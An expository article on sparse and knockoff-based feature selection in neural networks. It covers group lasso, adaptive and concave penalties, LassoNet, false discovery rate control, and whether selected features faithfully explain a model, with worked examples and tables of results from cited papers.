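# Sparse and Knockoff-Based Feature Selection in Deep Networks, and Whether the Selected Features Explain the Model

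## What feature selection in a neural network is for

Feature selection is the task of finding the few input variables that matter for the outcome a statistical model predicts, which statisticians call the response. Each input variable is a feature, such as the expression level of a gene, a pixel in a scan, or a column of a table. A linear model predicts the response from a weighted sum of the features, so a feature with weight zero has no effect on the prediction, and there is a large literature on choosing which weights to set to zero. Selecting features is harder in a neural network because each feature reaches the output along many paths at once. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the practical methods for neural networks as limited.

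### How a feature enters a network

The plainest kind of neural network is the feedforward network, which passes numbers through a stack of layers in one direction. In the notation of Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, slightly simplified, the first hidden layer takes the vector $x$ of features and computes

$$z_1 = \psi(W_1 x + t_1).$$

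Here $W_1$ is a table of weights with one row for each unit of the layer and one column for each feature, $t_1$ holds one constant per unit, and $\psi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent. Every later hidden layer applies the same operation to the previous layer's values, $z_a = \psi(W_a z_{a-1} + t_a)$, and the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. For a yes-or-no response, one more function converts that sum into a probability.

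Feature $j$ enters the network only through column $j$ of the first-layer weight matrix $W_1$. Each first-layer unit multiplies $x_j$ by its own entry in that column, and the higher layers receive only the first layer's outputs. If the whole column is zero, changing $x_j$ does not change the prediction.

Ordinary training does not produce such columns. It starts from small random weights and repeatedly shifts each one in the direction that lowers the prediction error on the training examples. In a finite sample, even a feature unrelated to the response will correlate with it slightly by chance, so training keeps making small changes to its weights, and nothing holds them at exactly zero. The resulting network is dense. With 5,000 genes and 50 units in the first layer, practically all of the 250,000 first-layer weights are nonzero, and every gene has at least a slight influence on the predictions.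 Exact zeros require an addition to training, such as a lasso penalty, which adds a term proportional to the sum of the absolute weights to the error being minimized.

### Why people select features

Feature selection can reduce the cost of collecting data. *LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of diagnosing disease from protein levels in a tissue sample, where measuring every protein is expensive. On a data set of protein levels in normal and trisomic mice, its method needed only about 35 proteins to reach its best classification accuracy, so a laboratory could measure only those proteins in future samples. *Dynamic Feature Selection from Variable Feature Sets Using Features of Features* (Takahashi, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2025) presents a method that chooses which features to measure for each new case when the measurable features differ from case to case.

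Using fewer features can also improve predictions on new data. Genome-wide studies often collect thousands or millions of features on a few hundred or a few thousand people. Feng and Simon note that researchers rarely fit neural networks to such data because a network would need far more observations to perform well. Removing features gives the network fewer ways to fit noise. This helps when the response depends on only a few features, but if it depends weakly on thousands, keeping only a few discards information.

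In science, the list of selected features may itself be the goal. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Panning for Gold* that genotyping now yields hundreds of thousands of genetic variations per person cheaply, and that nobody knows beforehand which of them bear on a given disease. Even with 20 known relevant variables, estimating exactly how the disease depends on them would take an astronomically large sample or a very restrictive model, so they ask only which variables the disease depends on. A biologist who tests the list in the laboratory wastes an experiment on each variable that was wrongly selected.

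People also want reasons for what a model does. If a network classifies a clinical image as malignant, doctors want to know which parts of the image drove the prediction (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018, *DeepPINK*). Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) add in *Hide&Seek* that experts can check these reasons against what they already know.

Different mistakes matter for each of these purposes. Someone who wants to save on measurements can keep either of two interchangeable proteins, but the choice matters a great deal to a biologist looking for the cause of a disease. Someone auditing a network needs to know what it responds to, even where that doesn't match the biology.

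### Three claims behind one list

The sentence "the method selected feature $j$" can therefore mean quite different things. To distinguish them, suppose a hospital trains a network to estimate the risk that a patient with an infection will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The network has three features: the patient's age, blood lactate measured by the laboratory, and blood lactate measured by a bedside device. Suppose also that the laboratory measurement is exact, that the bedside measurement is the laboratory measurement plus random device error, and that the true risk depends only on the laboratory measurement and age.

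The two lactate readings are so similar that a penalty on the weights may keep either one in a small sample. Suppose it keeps the bedside reading and sets the weights on the laboratory reading to zero. The trained network then predicts a risk of 90% whenever the bedside reading is above 4. Otherwise, the predicted risk in per cent is half the patient's age. The selected features are the bedside reading and age.

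This list can be read as a claim that the network's output does not depend on any feature left off it. That is true here, so changing the laboratory figure from 1 to 8 with the other features fixed does not change the estimated risk. Anyone can verify this without patient records, because the omitted feature's column of weights is zero. A feature with a nonzero column may still have no influence, however, since later layers can cancel its effect.

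The list can also be a claim that the response, sepsis, still depends on each listed feature once all the other features are known. Read this way, the list wrongly includes the bedside reading, which adds nothing once the laboratory figure and the age are known, and wrongly omits the laboratory figure, which does add something. Inspecting the weights cannot reveal either error, because the claim is about patients. Supporting the claim requires data and assumptions about how the data arose.

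Finally, someone may take the list to mean that these features produced a particular patient's score. For example, a patient aged 70 with a bedside reading of 6 has a score of 90%. The score would also have been 90% at age 30, so age played no part in it, although age is on the list. A second patient, also aged 70, has a reading of 1 and a score of 35%. Age determines this patient's score, and the reading matters only because it is below 4.

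*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) made much the same distinction between the network and the response for scores that rate each feature's contribution to a prediction, and argued that the right choice depends on the application. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) is for users who do not have this choice because they have data and predictions but cannot run the model on their own inputs. It can aim only at explanations that are true to the data.

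### One list for everyone, or one for each input

Global selection means choosing one subset of features for the whole data set. Lemhadri and colleagues define it as finding a prediction function $f$ and a subset $S$ that together minimize the average error of $f(x_S)$, where $x_S$ keeps only the features in $S$. Trying every subset is impractical except in small problems, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

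Per-input selection, which most papers call instance-wise, means choosing a different subset of features for each example. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a way of interpreting a given model. In one of the paper's synthetic data sets, the first feature falls into one of two clusters. Four other features together determine the response in one cluster, and a separate four determine it in the other. A global selection has to keep all nine features, although no single example involves more than five. Ellinson and colleagues observe that medicine has similar cases, because the route to a diagnosis can differ between patients.

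The formal target is the smallest subset $S$ for which

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x),$$

so that the chosen values predict the response $y$ as well as the full input does. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) notes that $p$ may be either the distribution that generated the data or a trained model. Per-input selection can thus concern a patient's actual risk or the network's estimate of it, and the formula looks the same in both cases. Applied to the hospital's network, it returns the bedside reading alone for the patient with a reading of 6, and the bedside reading together with age for the patient with a reading of 1.

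### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model produces its outputs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the hospital example, the explanation "The network relies on laboratory lactate and age" would satisfy most doctors and names the right causes of risk, but it is false of a network that ignores the laboratory figure. For that network, "The network relies on the bedside reading and age" is faithful, though medically second-best.

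Mistaking a persuasive explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also find no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, and they argue for treating it as a matter of degree rather than yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still states that researchers can assess faithfulness only through indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions.

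Feature selection partly reduces the difficulty of explaining a network. If a feature's first-layer weights are all zero, the network's output cannot vary with that feature, because its value is always multiplied by zero. But the zero weights don't show which of the remaining features affected the output, or how.

### Counting the errors

Claims about the response need a precise idea of an irrelevant feature. Candès and colleagues define a null feature as one that is independent of the response given all the other features:

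$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j},$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for every feature except $X_j$. In words, a null feature carries no further information once one knows the rest. The bedside reading is null in this sense, even though on its own it predicts sepsis rather well. The opposite can happen too. Toss two fair coins and let the response be 1 exactly when they differ: either coin alone reveals nothing about the response, yet together they determine it, and neither is null.

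Under this definition, features that matter can count as null when they duplicate one another exactly. If the bedside device had no error, each lactate reading would be redundant given the other, so both would be null even though lactate matters. Any device error, however small, removes the problem in theory, but nearly identical features are still hard to distinguish with a finite sample.

A selection can go wrong by including null features or by missing relevant ones. The false discovery proportion is the share of selected features that are null, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value over repeated samples of data. Power is the expected share of the truly relevant features that the method selects. Suppose a method selects 10 features, 2 of them null, and 16 features are truly relevant. The false discovery proportion is 2/10 = 0.2, and the method has found 8/16 = 0.5 of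 the relevant features. Both figures describe a single list, while the FDR and power are averages. A method that holds the FDR at 0.2 may still return a list with a much higher false discovery proportion on a particular data set, if lower proportions on other data sets offset it.

By convention, the false discovery proportion of an empty list is zero, so a method that selects nothing has an FDR of zero even though it finds nothing. This is why Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, asks for both FDR and power in any assessment. Lu and colleagues saw this problem in a simulation with 200 features, 10 of which mattered. A standard network combined with an error-control procedure had an FDR of zero and a power of zero, while their own design had an FDR of 0.042 and a power of 1.

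That procedure uses knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features that serve as controls. Good knockoffs are difficult to make when the features depend on one another in complicated ways, so some researchers use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make them. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce samples that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones.

Lasso penalties were first used in neural networks mainly to learn a compact structure. Sun penalised all the weights in 1999, and later work penalised whole groups of weights, before Feng and Simon applied lasso penalties to the inputs. Error control was developed in statistics. Barber and Candès published the knockoff procedure for linear models in 2015, Candès and colleagues extended it beyond linear models a year later, and Lu and colleagues designed a neural network that uses it in 2018. In *Interpretability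 and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) review the penalised and knockoff networks as ways to reach the same goal, and consider control of the false discovery rate (FDR) an important advantage of the knockoff network.

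## Lasso penalties on first-layer weights

In a linear model with $n$ examples and weights $\beta$, the lasso minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i^\top \beta)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|,$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A single weight is enough to see where the exact zeros come from. Suppose the weight would take the value $z$ without a penalty, and that the lasso has to minimize $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2 + \lambda|\theta|$. As $\theta$ moves from zero towards $z$, the error term falls at an initial rate of $|z|$, while the penalty rises at the constant rate $\lambda$. If $|z|$ is at most $\lambda$, the move does not pay and $\theta$ stays at exactly zero. Otherwise $\theta$ stops $\lambda$ short of $z$, where the two rates are equal. The solution is

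$$S_\lambda(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \lambda,\, 0),$$

which statisticians call soft-thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.5 and a value of −0.2 becomes 0. A ridge penalty, $\lambda\theta^2$, would also take 0.8 to 0.5, but it would take −0.2 to −0.125. Its slope vanishes at zero, so it shrinks small weights without removing them.

A network has no such formula for its best weights, so training alternates between two steps. A gradient step lowers the prediction error, and a proximal step then soft-thresholds the weights by the step size times $\lambda$. Without the proximal step, weights rarely reach exactly zero, because gradient descent on the penalty moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, a weight of 0.003 jumps to −0.007 and then back. In *Ensembled sparse-input hierarchical networks for high-dimensional datasets*, Feng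 and Simon (2020) observe that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, does not shrink weights to exactly zero, and they run proximal steps after Adam has converged. In *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, Dinh and Ho (2020) use Adam alone and count a feature as removed when the length of its weight vector falls below 0.001.

### Removing all of a feature's weights at once

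A feature drops out of a network only when all its first-layer weights are zero. The lasso thresholds each weight separately and, as Dinh and Ho point out, does nothing to bring a feature's weights to zero together. Suppose the first layer has 50 units and the lasso removes 90% of the weights on null features at random. The probability that all 50 weights of a given null feature are removed is then $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The network would have few connections but still use nearly every feature. Real weights are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative.

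Feng and Simon's 2020 network avoids the problem by multiplying each feature by a single learned number before the first layer and applying the lasso to that number. The more common solution is the group lasso, which penalises the length of the feature's whole weight vector. If $w_j$ is column $j$ of the first-layer matrix $W_1$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_j \|w_j\|_2,$$

where $\|w_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the column. After a gradient step of size $\eta$, the proximal step is

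$$w_j \leftarrow \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{\|w_j\|_2},\, 0\right) w_j.$$

The group lasso's proximal step shortens each input feature's vector of first-layer weights by $\eta\lambda$ and keeps its direction, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. If the vector is no longer than $\eta\lambda$, all its weights become zero in the same step.

For example, suppose the first layer has two units. After a gradient step, feature A has weights (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and feature B has weights (0.12, 0.05), with length 0.13. The lasso with a threshold of 0.1 shrinks B to (0.02, 0), which keeps it in the network. Removing B requires a threshold of 0.12, which shortens A by a third, to (0.18, 0.28). The group lasso removes B at a threshold of 0.13 and shortens A by 26%, to (0.222, 0.296). The difference grows with the width of the layer, because the lasso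 subtracts its threshold from each of A's weights, while the group lasso subtracts it once from A's length. With 50 units, random noise in B's weights and large weights throughout A, removing B with the lasso typically shortens A more than twice as much as removing it with the group lasso.

A group can also span several features. Li, Nuechterlein and colleagues (2019), in *Sparsely Grouped Input Variables for Neural Networks*, used recordings of the eye movements of 64 children, half of them with autism, in response to 109 stimuli. Each stimulus yields dozens of features, and researchers can leave it out of future sessions only if the network uses none of them. Their method dropped 89.9% of the stimuli and still classified the children satisfactorily.

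The same researchers tested the group penalty on RNA sequences with seven positions. Plain stochastic gradient descent did not remove any positions, even with the penalty. Their algorithm deletes a group if doing so raises the error by less than a threshold. With one position deleted, the correlation score they used to measure accuracy fell only from 0.656 to 0.641.

### Sparse-input networks

Feng and Simon combined the lasso and the group lasso in their sparse-input networks of 2017. Training minimizes

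$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda_0 \sum_{a \ge 2} \|W_a\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \Big[(1-\alpha)\|w_j\|_1 + \alpha \|w_j\|_2\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error on one example and $\|w_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights in column $j$. The middle term is a ridge penalty on the upper layers. The last term is the sparse group lasso, in which $\alpha$ sets the balance between the lasso ($\alpha = 0$) and the group lasso ($\alpha = 1$). The group part removes features, and the lasso part thins out the connections of those that remain. The proximal step soft-thresholds every first-layer weight by $\eta\lambda(1-\alpha)$ and then shortens each column by $\eta\lambda\alpha$.

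In a simulation with 50 features, 6 of them relevant, the balance between the lasso and group lasso penalties made little difference to prediction. The mean squared error was 0.009 when the group lasso dominated and 0.010 when the lasso dominated, though the lasso left a larger share of the weight on irrelevant features.

The main theorem bounds the excess loss, which is the gap between the expected error of the trained network and that of the best network with the same architecture. Suppose the best network uses only $s$ of the $p$ features. For a fixed architecture, and ignoring logarithms of $n$, the excess loss is then at most of the order

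$$\frac{s^{5/2} \log p}{n}.$$

The bound therefore grows slowly as irrelevant features are added. Going from 100 features to 10,000 doubles $\log p$ and so doubles the bound, whereas doubling the number of relevant features multiplies it by 5.7. The total weight on the irrelevant features also converges to zero, at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{\log p / n}$.

These results need strong assumptions. The hidden units must use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), the upper-layer weights must be bounded in size, and the trained weights must be a global minimum of the penalised error. Feng and Simon's algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a critical point, which may be a much worse solution, and they acknowledge this gap between algorithm and theory. The bound is also not useful for very deep networks, because its constants can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

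To test how the excess loss depends on the number of features $p$, Feng and Simon trained networks on 200 examples with between 25 and 400 features and regressed the excess loss on both $p$ and $\log p$. The coefficients were 0.0003 for $p$ and 0.031 for $\log p$, and they concluded that the growth is logarithmic, as the theorem predicts. However, $p$ varies far more than $\log p$ over the tested range, so the linear term adds about 0.11 to the excess loss and the logarithmic term about 0.09. The experiment therefore does not rule out linear growth. The results for sample size matched the theory more closely, with an estimated exponent of 1.03 against a predicted value of 1.

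On real data, the sparse-input network's advantage over simpler methods depended on the problem. In 71 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes each, it predicted vitamin production with a mean squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.128 for a linear lasso and 0.145 for a network with only a ridge penalty. The standard errors for the sparse-input network and the linear lasso were about 0.009, so the difference between them is slight. On leukaemia samples with 12,625 genes, logistic regression with a lasso penalty had a slightly lower error than the network. The clearest gain came in predicting how strongly short protein fragments bind to immune receptors, which depends on interactions between amino acids. On the largest of three such data sets, the network had an error of 0.147, compared with 0.247 for the linear lasso and 0.161 for a random forest, but it kept an average of 154 of the 297 features,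 more than half.

### The rescaling problem

A penalty on the first layer alone can fail completely. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, a)$ for an input $a$, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For any $c > 1$, dividing all first-layer weights and constants by $c$ and multiplying the second-layer weights by $c$ shrinks the penalty without changing the network's function.

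The network $f(x) = 2\max(0,\, 0.5x)$ has one feature and one hidden unit. The network $20\max(0,\, 0.05x)$ computes the same function, but its first-layer weight is ten times smaller, and so is its penalty. Dividing the first-layer weight by a larger factor, and multiplying the output weight by the same factor, brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without removing any feature or changing any prediction.

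The ridge penalty on the upper layers prevents this, because it grows as the second-layer weights grow. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, give this as a reason for including one, and *GRIP2* (2026), which builds a score for use with knockoffs from first-layer weights, adds a squared penalty to the deeper layers for the same purpose. In the one-unit network, with first-layer weight $w$ and second-layer weight $v$, the two penalties after rescaling add up to

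$$\frac{\lambda |w|}{c} + \lambda_0 c^2 v^2.$$

With $w = 0.5$, $v = 2$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.001$, the sum is smallest at $c \approx 1.8$, where it equals about 0.041. Without the ridge term, no finite $c$ would minimize it. If $\lambda_0$ is a thousand times smaller, the best $c$ rises to about 18 and the sum falls to a tenth of its former value. The ridge strength therefore affects how heavily each feature is penalized, even though the ridge term contains no first-layer weights. Feng and Simon usually fix $\lambda_0$ at 0.001 or less because prediction error is not very sensitive to it. This works if one tunes $\lambda$ afterwards, but the same $\lambda$ can penalize features quite differently in two networks with different ridge penalties.

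*A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (2026) treats the freedom to rescale as an advantage. In an ordinary sparse model, a stronger penalty improves feature selection but biases the predictions. In the tensor network, other parameters can grow to offset the shrinkage, so the paper's theory allows a stronger selection penalty without a worse rate of prediction error. This requires keeping the strengths of the different penalties in proportion and the parameters bounded.

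### Selecting exactly the right features

A method is selection-consistent if the probability that it selects exactly the relevant features approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. A network may predict almost perfectly without selecting the right features, for example if it gives a null feature weights of 0.0001. Feng and Simon's theorem does not establish selection consistency, because weights can converge to zero without ever equalling it. Selection consistency concerns only the limit, so unlike control of the false discovery rate, it does not bound the expected share of null features in a list from 500 patients.

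The group lasso tends to keep null features because it applies the same $\lambda$ to every feature. A value large enough to remove the null features also shrinks the weight vectors of the relevant ones, which makes the predictions worse. Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by prediction error on held-out data, which favours a smaller value that leaves null features in the model. Luo and Halabi say the extra features compensate for the excessive shrinkage of the relevant ones.

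The adaptive group lasso addresses this by training twice. The first round, usually with the ordinary group lasso, gives an estimate $\hat w_j$ of each feature's weight vector. The second round uses the penalty

$$\zeta \sum_j \frac{\|w_j\|_2}{\|\hat w_j\|_2^{\gamma}},$$

where $\zeta$ sets the overall strength and $\gamma$ is a positive number, which Dinh and Ho set to 2 in their experiments. If the first round gives one feature a vector of length 0.5 and another a vector of length 0.05, the penalty multipliers in the second round are 4 and 400. The second feature has to improve the predictions far more to stay in the network.

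Dinh and Ho's first paper shows that this procedure is selection-consistent. Suppose a null feature still has nonzero weights after the second round. Setting them to zero would raise the training error by at most a constant times the length of the weight vector, and would lower the penalty by $\zeta / \|\hat w_j\|_2^{\gamma}$ times that length. As the sample grows, the first-round estimate for a null feature shrinks towards zero, so for a suitable $\zeta$ the decrease in the penalty eventually exceeds the increase in training error. The nonzero weights therefore cannot minimize the penalized training error. The first-round estimates of relevant features stay away from zero, so their penalty multipliers remain bounded.

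Different weights can produce the same function, which complicates the analysis. Exchanging two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, as does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit. The first paper covers networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and assumes that no smaller network computes the true function, which leaves only a finite number of equivalent weight settings. Deeper or oversized networks can have infinitely many. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) handles these cases with an inequality that bounds the distance to the nearest optimal weights by a power of the excess error.

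Their extended theorem covers feedforward and convolutional networks and many residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. The activation functions must be analytic, meaning that a power series represents them around every point. Tanh is analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. The theorem still holds if the network is larger than the data require. By contrast, Dinh and Ho note that a curvature condition in Feng and Simon's theorem fails for a network of the wrong size.

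The theorem also assumes that a network of the chosen architecture generated the responses, apart from random noise, and that training finds a global minimum. The number of features stays fixed as the sample grows, so the theorem does not apply to genetic studies with many more genes than patients. The inputs must have a positive density throughout their domain, so no input can be an exact copy of another. Inputs may be strongly correlated, but the choice between them can then be unstable in any real sample.

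Dinh and Ho simulated 100 data sets of 5,000 examples each from networks with three hidden layers. Ten of the 50 features were relevant. The adaptive group lasso selected exactly those ten in 63 data sets, and the ordinary group lasso did so in none. Except in one run where both methods fitted a constant, the group lasso kept every relevant feature but also some irrelevant ones. The adaptive version sometimes removed relevant features. For both methods, Dinh and Ho chose the penalty strength from a coarse grid by prediction error, which may partly explain the group lasso's failure. They do not claim to have proved that the group lasso is inconsistent.

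More recent theory lets the number of features grow with the sample size $n$. *Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity* (2026) puts a group penalty on a first layer shared by several prediction tasks, and proves that this penalty selects the right features under conditions similar to those in earlier work. In one case the paper works out, the number of features grows as a power of $\log n$, which is slow. Going from 1,000 examples to a million doubles $\log n$, so if the power is 2, the number of features can only quadruple.

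### Concave penalties

Concave penalties also spare the relevant features, but without a first round of training. Luo and Halabi apply two of them to the length $t$ of each feature's weight vector. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) is

$$\rho(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda t - \dfrac{t^2}{2a} & \text{if } t \le a\lambda, \\[2mm] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } t > a\lambda, \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is a fixed number. Near zero its slope is $\lambda$, the same as for the lasso, so short vectors still vanish. The slope then falls steadily and reaches zero at $t = a\lambda$. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) is similar but keeps the full slope up to $t = \lambda$ before it starts to fall.

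In the earlier example, with $a = 3$, a step size of 1 and $\lambda = 0.13$, the proximal step for MCP removes feature B, whose vector has length 0.13. It leaves feature A at (0.3, 0.4) because A's length of 0.5 is above $a\lambda = 0.39$. The group lasso would shorten A by 26%.

When the penalty is not convex, the result can depend heavily on where training starts. This problem also exists with the lasso, because the error of a neural network is not convex. Luo and Halabi start with a very small $\lambda$ and a network that uses nearly all features, then gradually raise $\lambda$, starting each round from the previous solution. When they tried the reverse order, which is usual for linear models, the network kept using the few features selected first until it suddenly began using all of them. LassoNet also moves from dense to sparse networks. Luo and Halabi estimate that training over a path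 of 50 penalty strengths can take about as much computation as training a single network, since each round is short and the number of inputs falls as $\lambda$ rises.

Their simulations used independent, normally distributed features, four of which were relevant. The table gives averages over 200 simulations, each with 500 examples and 1,000 features. In the survival simulations, the response was the time until an event such as death, and every event was observed.

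| Response | Features kept, group lasso | Relevant features missed, group lasso | Features kept, MCP | Relevant features missed, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 245.0 | 29.2% | 4.1 | 5.8% |
| Yes or no | 165.4 | 21.5% | 6.5 | 16.2% |
| Survival time | 184.8 | 20.0% | 4.1 | 1.5% |

For the continuous response, the group lasso kept 245 features, about 99% of them irrelevant, and still missed more than a quarter of the relevant ones. MCP was nearly perfect for the same response. For the yes-or-no response, MCP selected 6.5 features on average, and about three of them, or nearly half, were irrelevant. Its false positive rate was still only 0.3%, because that rate is a share of all 996 irrelevant features. SCAD performed much like MCP throughout.

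Independent features are the easiest case for any selection method, and the gain in prediction was smaller on real data. Luo and Halabi analysed 631 men with advanced prostate cancer, using 635 genetic and clinical variables. The group lasso, MCP and SCAD predicted survival about equally well, although the two concave penalties, MCP and SCAD, used fewer variables. Nobody knows which variables are relevant, so the comparison cannot show which method selected them more accurately. *GRIP2* includes another family of concave penalties among its options, which raise the length of the weight vector to a power below 1.

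All of these methods depend on gradient descent finding a good solution. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* avoids this by selecting features before training a network. It uses Stein's formula, which writes the average second derivatives of an unknown function as averages of the response multiplied by terms derived from the input distribution. If a feature is irrelevant, every second derivative that involves it is zero. The paper proves selection consistency for a broad class of smooth functions, and the selected features do not depend on the number of layers or units. However, the formula requires information about the density of the inputs. Used alone, it also misses features with purely linear effects, because their second derivatives are zero too.

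## LassoNet and learned gates

The group lasso removes a feature by shrinking all of its first-layer weights to zero. Another approach gives each feature a single learned number that works as a switch. In LassoNet, this number is the weight on a direct connection from the feature to the output. In gate methods, it multiplies the feature before the first layer.

### How LassoNet ties a feature to one weight

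Lemhadri and colleagues add a linear model to a feedforward network $g_W$, so the prediction is

$$f(x) = \theta^\top x + g_W(x),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight on the direct connection from feature $j$ to the output. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta, W) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |W_{jk}| \le M\,|\theta_j| \ \text{ for every } j \text{ and } k.$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction error, $W_{jk}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to unit $k$ of the first hidden layer, and $M$ is a fixed number. If $\theta_j$ is zero, the constraint forces all of feature $j$'s first-layer weights to zero, so neither the linear model nor the network uses the feature.

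$M$ sets how much nonlinearity each feature may have for a given direct weight. When $M = 0$, every first-layer weight is zero, leaving only the linear model with its lasso penalty. As $M$ goes to infinity, even a tiny $\theta_j$ allows first-layer weights of any size, so the penalty loses its effect and the model becomes an ordinary unpenalized network. Lemhadri and colleagues use $M = 10$ in their experiments and suggest choosing it on held-out data when the default is unsuitable.

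The constraint favours features with a linear effect but does not require one. If the response depends only on the square of a feature, $\theta_j$ still has to be nonzero, but the hidden units can cancel the unwanted linear term.

LassoNet's objective does not penalize the later layers, so in a ReLU network it has the rescaling problem described earlier. If the hidden units learn the linear part, $\theta_j$ can shrink along with the first-layer weights, so in theory the penalty can approach zero without removing any feature. LassoNet does remove features in practice, probably because training runs for only a limited number of rounds at each value of $\lambda$, which gives the weights little time to change that much.

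### The proximal step by hand

After each gradient step, LassoNet adjusts $\theta_j$ and the first-layer weights together. For each feature, it looks for the new values $b$ and $w_k$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12(\theta_j - b)^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_k (W_{jk} - w_k)^2 + t\,|b| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |w_k| \le M|b|,$$

where the threshold $t$ is the step size times $\lambda$. This problem is not convex, but Lemhadri and colleagues give an algorithm, Hier-Prox, that always finds its global minimum. It sorts the feature's first-layer weights by size and supposes that the $m$ largest have to be cut back to the limit $M|b|$. That limit would then be

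$$\frac{M}{1 + mM^2}\,\max\!\Big(|\theta_j| + M \cdot (\text{sum of the } m \text{ largest } |W_{jk}|) - t,\; 0\Big).$$

The algorithm tries $m = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and stops at the first value for which the $m$ largest weights are at or above the limit and the rest are at or below it.

In an example with $M = 1$, $\theta = 0.5$, first-layer weights of 0.4 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.3, setting $m = 0$ gives a limit of $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, which is inconsistent because the weight of 0.4 exceeds it. Setting $m = 1$ gives a limit of $(0.5 + 0.4 - 0.3)/2 = 0.3$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The step therefore sets $\theta$ to 0.3 and the weights to 0.3 and 0.1. Soft-thresholding $\theta$ alone would give 0.2. The larger $\theta$ increases the penalty but lets the first weight stay closer to 0.4.

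With a threshold of 1.2, the limit is zero for every $m$, and the feature is removed. This happens once the threshold reaches $|\theta_j| + M\sum_k |W_{jk}|$, which is 1.0 in the example. Large first-layer weights can therefore keep a feature in the model even if its direct weight is small. If $\theta$ were only 0.01, a threshold of 0.3 would raise it to 0.07 and cut both first-layer weights to 0.07, whereas soft-thresholding $\theta$ alone would remove the feature. At the default $M = 10$, the first-layer weights count ten times as much in this sum, and the original feature would remain at any threshold below 5.5.

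### From a dense network to a sparse one

LassoNet first trains a network on all the features without a penalty. It then raises $\lambda$ by a small percentage, trains for a fixed number of rounds starting from the previous weights, and repeats this until no features remain. One run produces a sequence of networks, from dense to sparse, and the analyst can choose among them by prediction error on held-out data. Lemhadri and colleagues estimate that the full sequence takes about as much computation as training a single model, because consecutive networks are similar.

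When Lemhadri and colleagues started from a sparse network and gradually added features, training got stuck in solutions that predicted new data worse than those reached from a dense start. Luo and Halabi's concave penalties also worked better with a dense start.

The main experiment compares LassoNet with three older selection methods on six data sets. The Fisher score rates each feature by how well it separates the classes, HSIC-Lasso detects nonlinear dependence, and principal feature analysis (PFA) picks features that represent the rest. Each of the four methods selected 50 features, and a new network with one hidden layer then learned to classify from those features alone. The reported accuracy is therefore that of the new network, which matters if the selected features are meant to explain the LassoNet model that chose them.

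| Data set | Features | Accuracy, all features | Best older method, 50 features | LassoNet, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse proteins | 77 | 0.990 | 0.958 (HSIC-Lasso) | 0.958 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.928 | 0.873 (PFA) | 0.873 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.833 | 0.793 (PFA) | 0.800 |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 617 | 0.953 | 0.877 (HSIC-Lasso) | 0.885 |
| COIL-20 (photographed objects) | 400 | 0.996 | 0.986 (Fisher score) | 0.991 |
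| Activity (smartphone sensors) | 561 | 0.853 | 0.829 (HSIC-Lasso) | 0.849 |

LassoNet was the best method or tied for best on every data set, though often by a small margin. The COIL-20 test set has 288 images, and LassoNet's lead there is only one or two images. Its gain was clearest on the Activity data, where 50 of the 561 sensor features were almost as good as all 561. On ISOLET, by contrast, reducing 617 features to 50 lowered the accuracy from 0.953 to 0.885.

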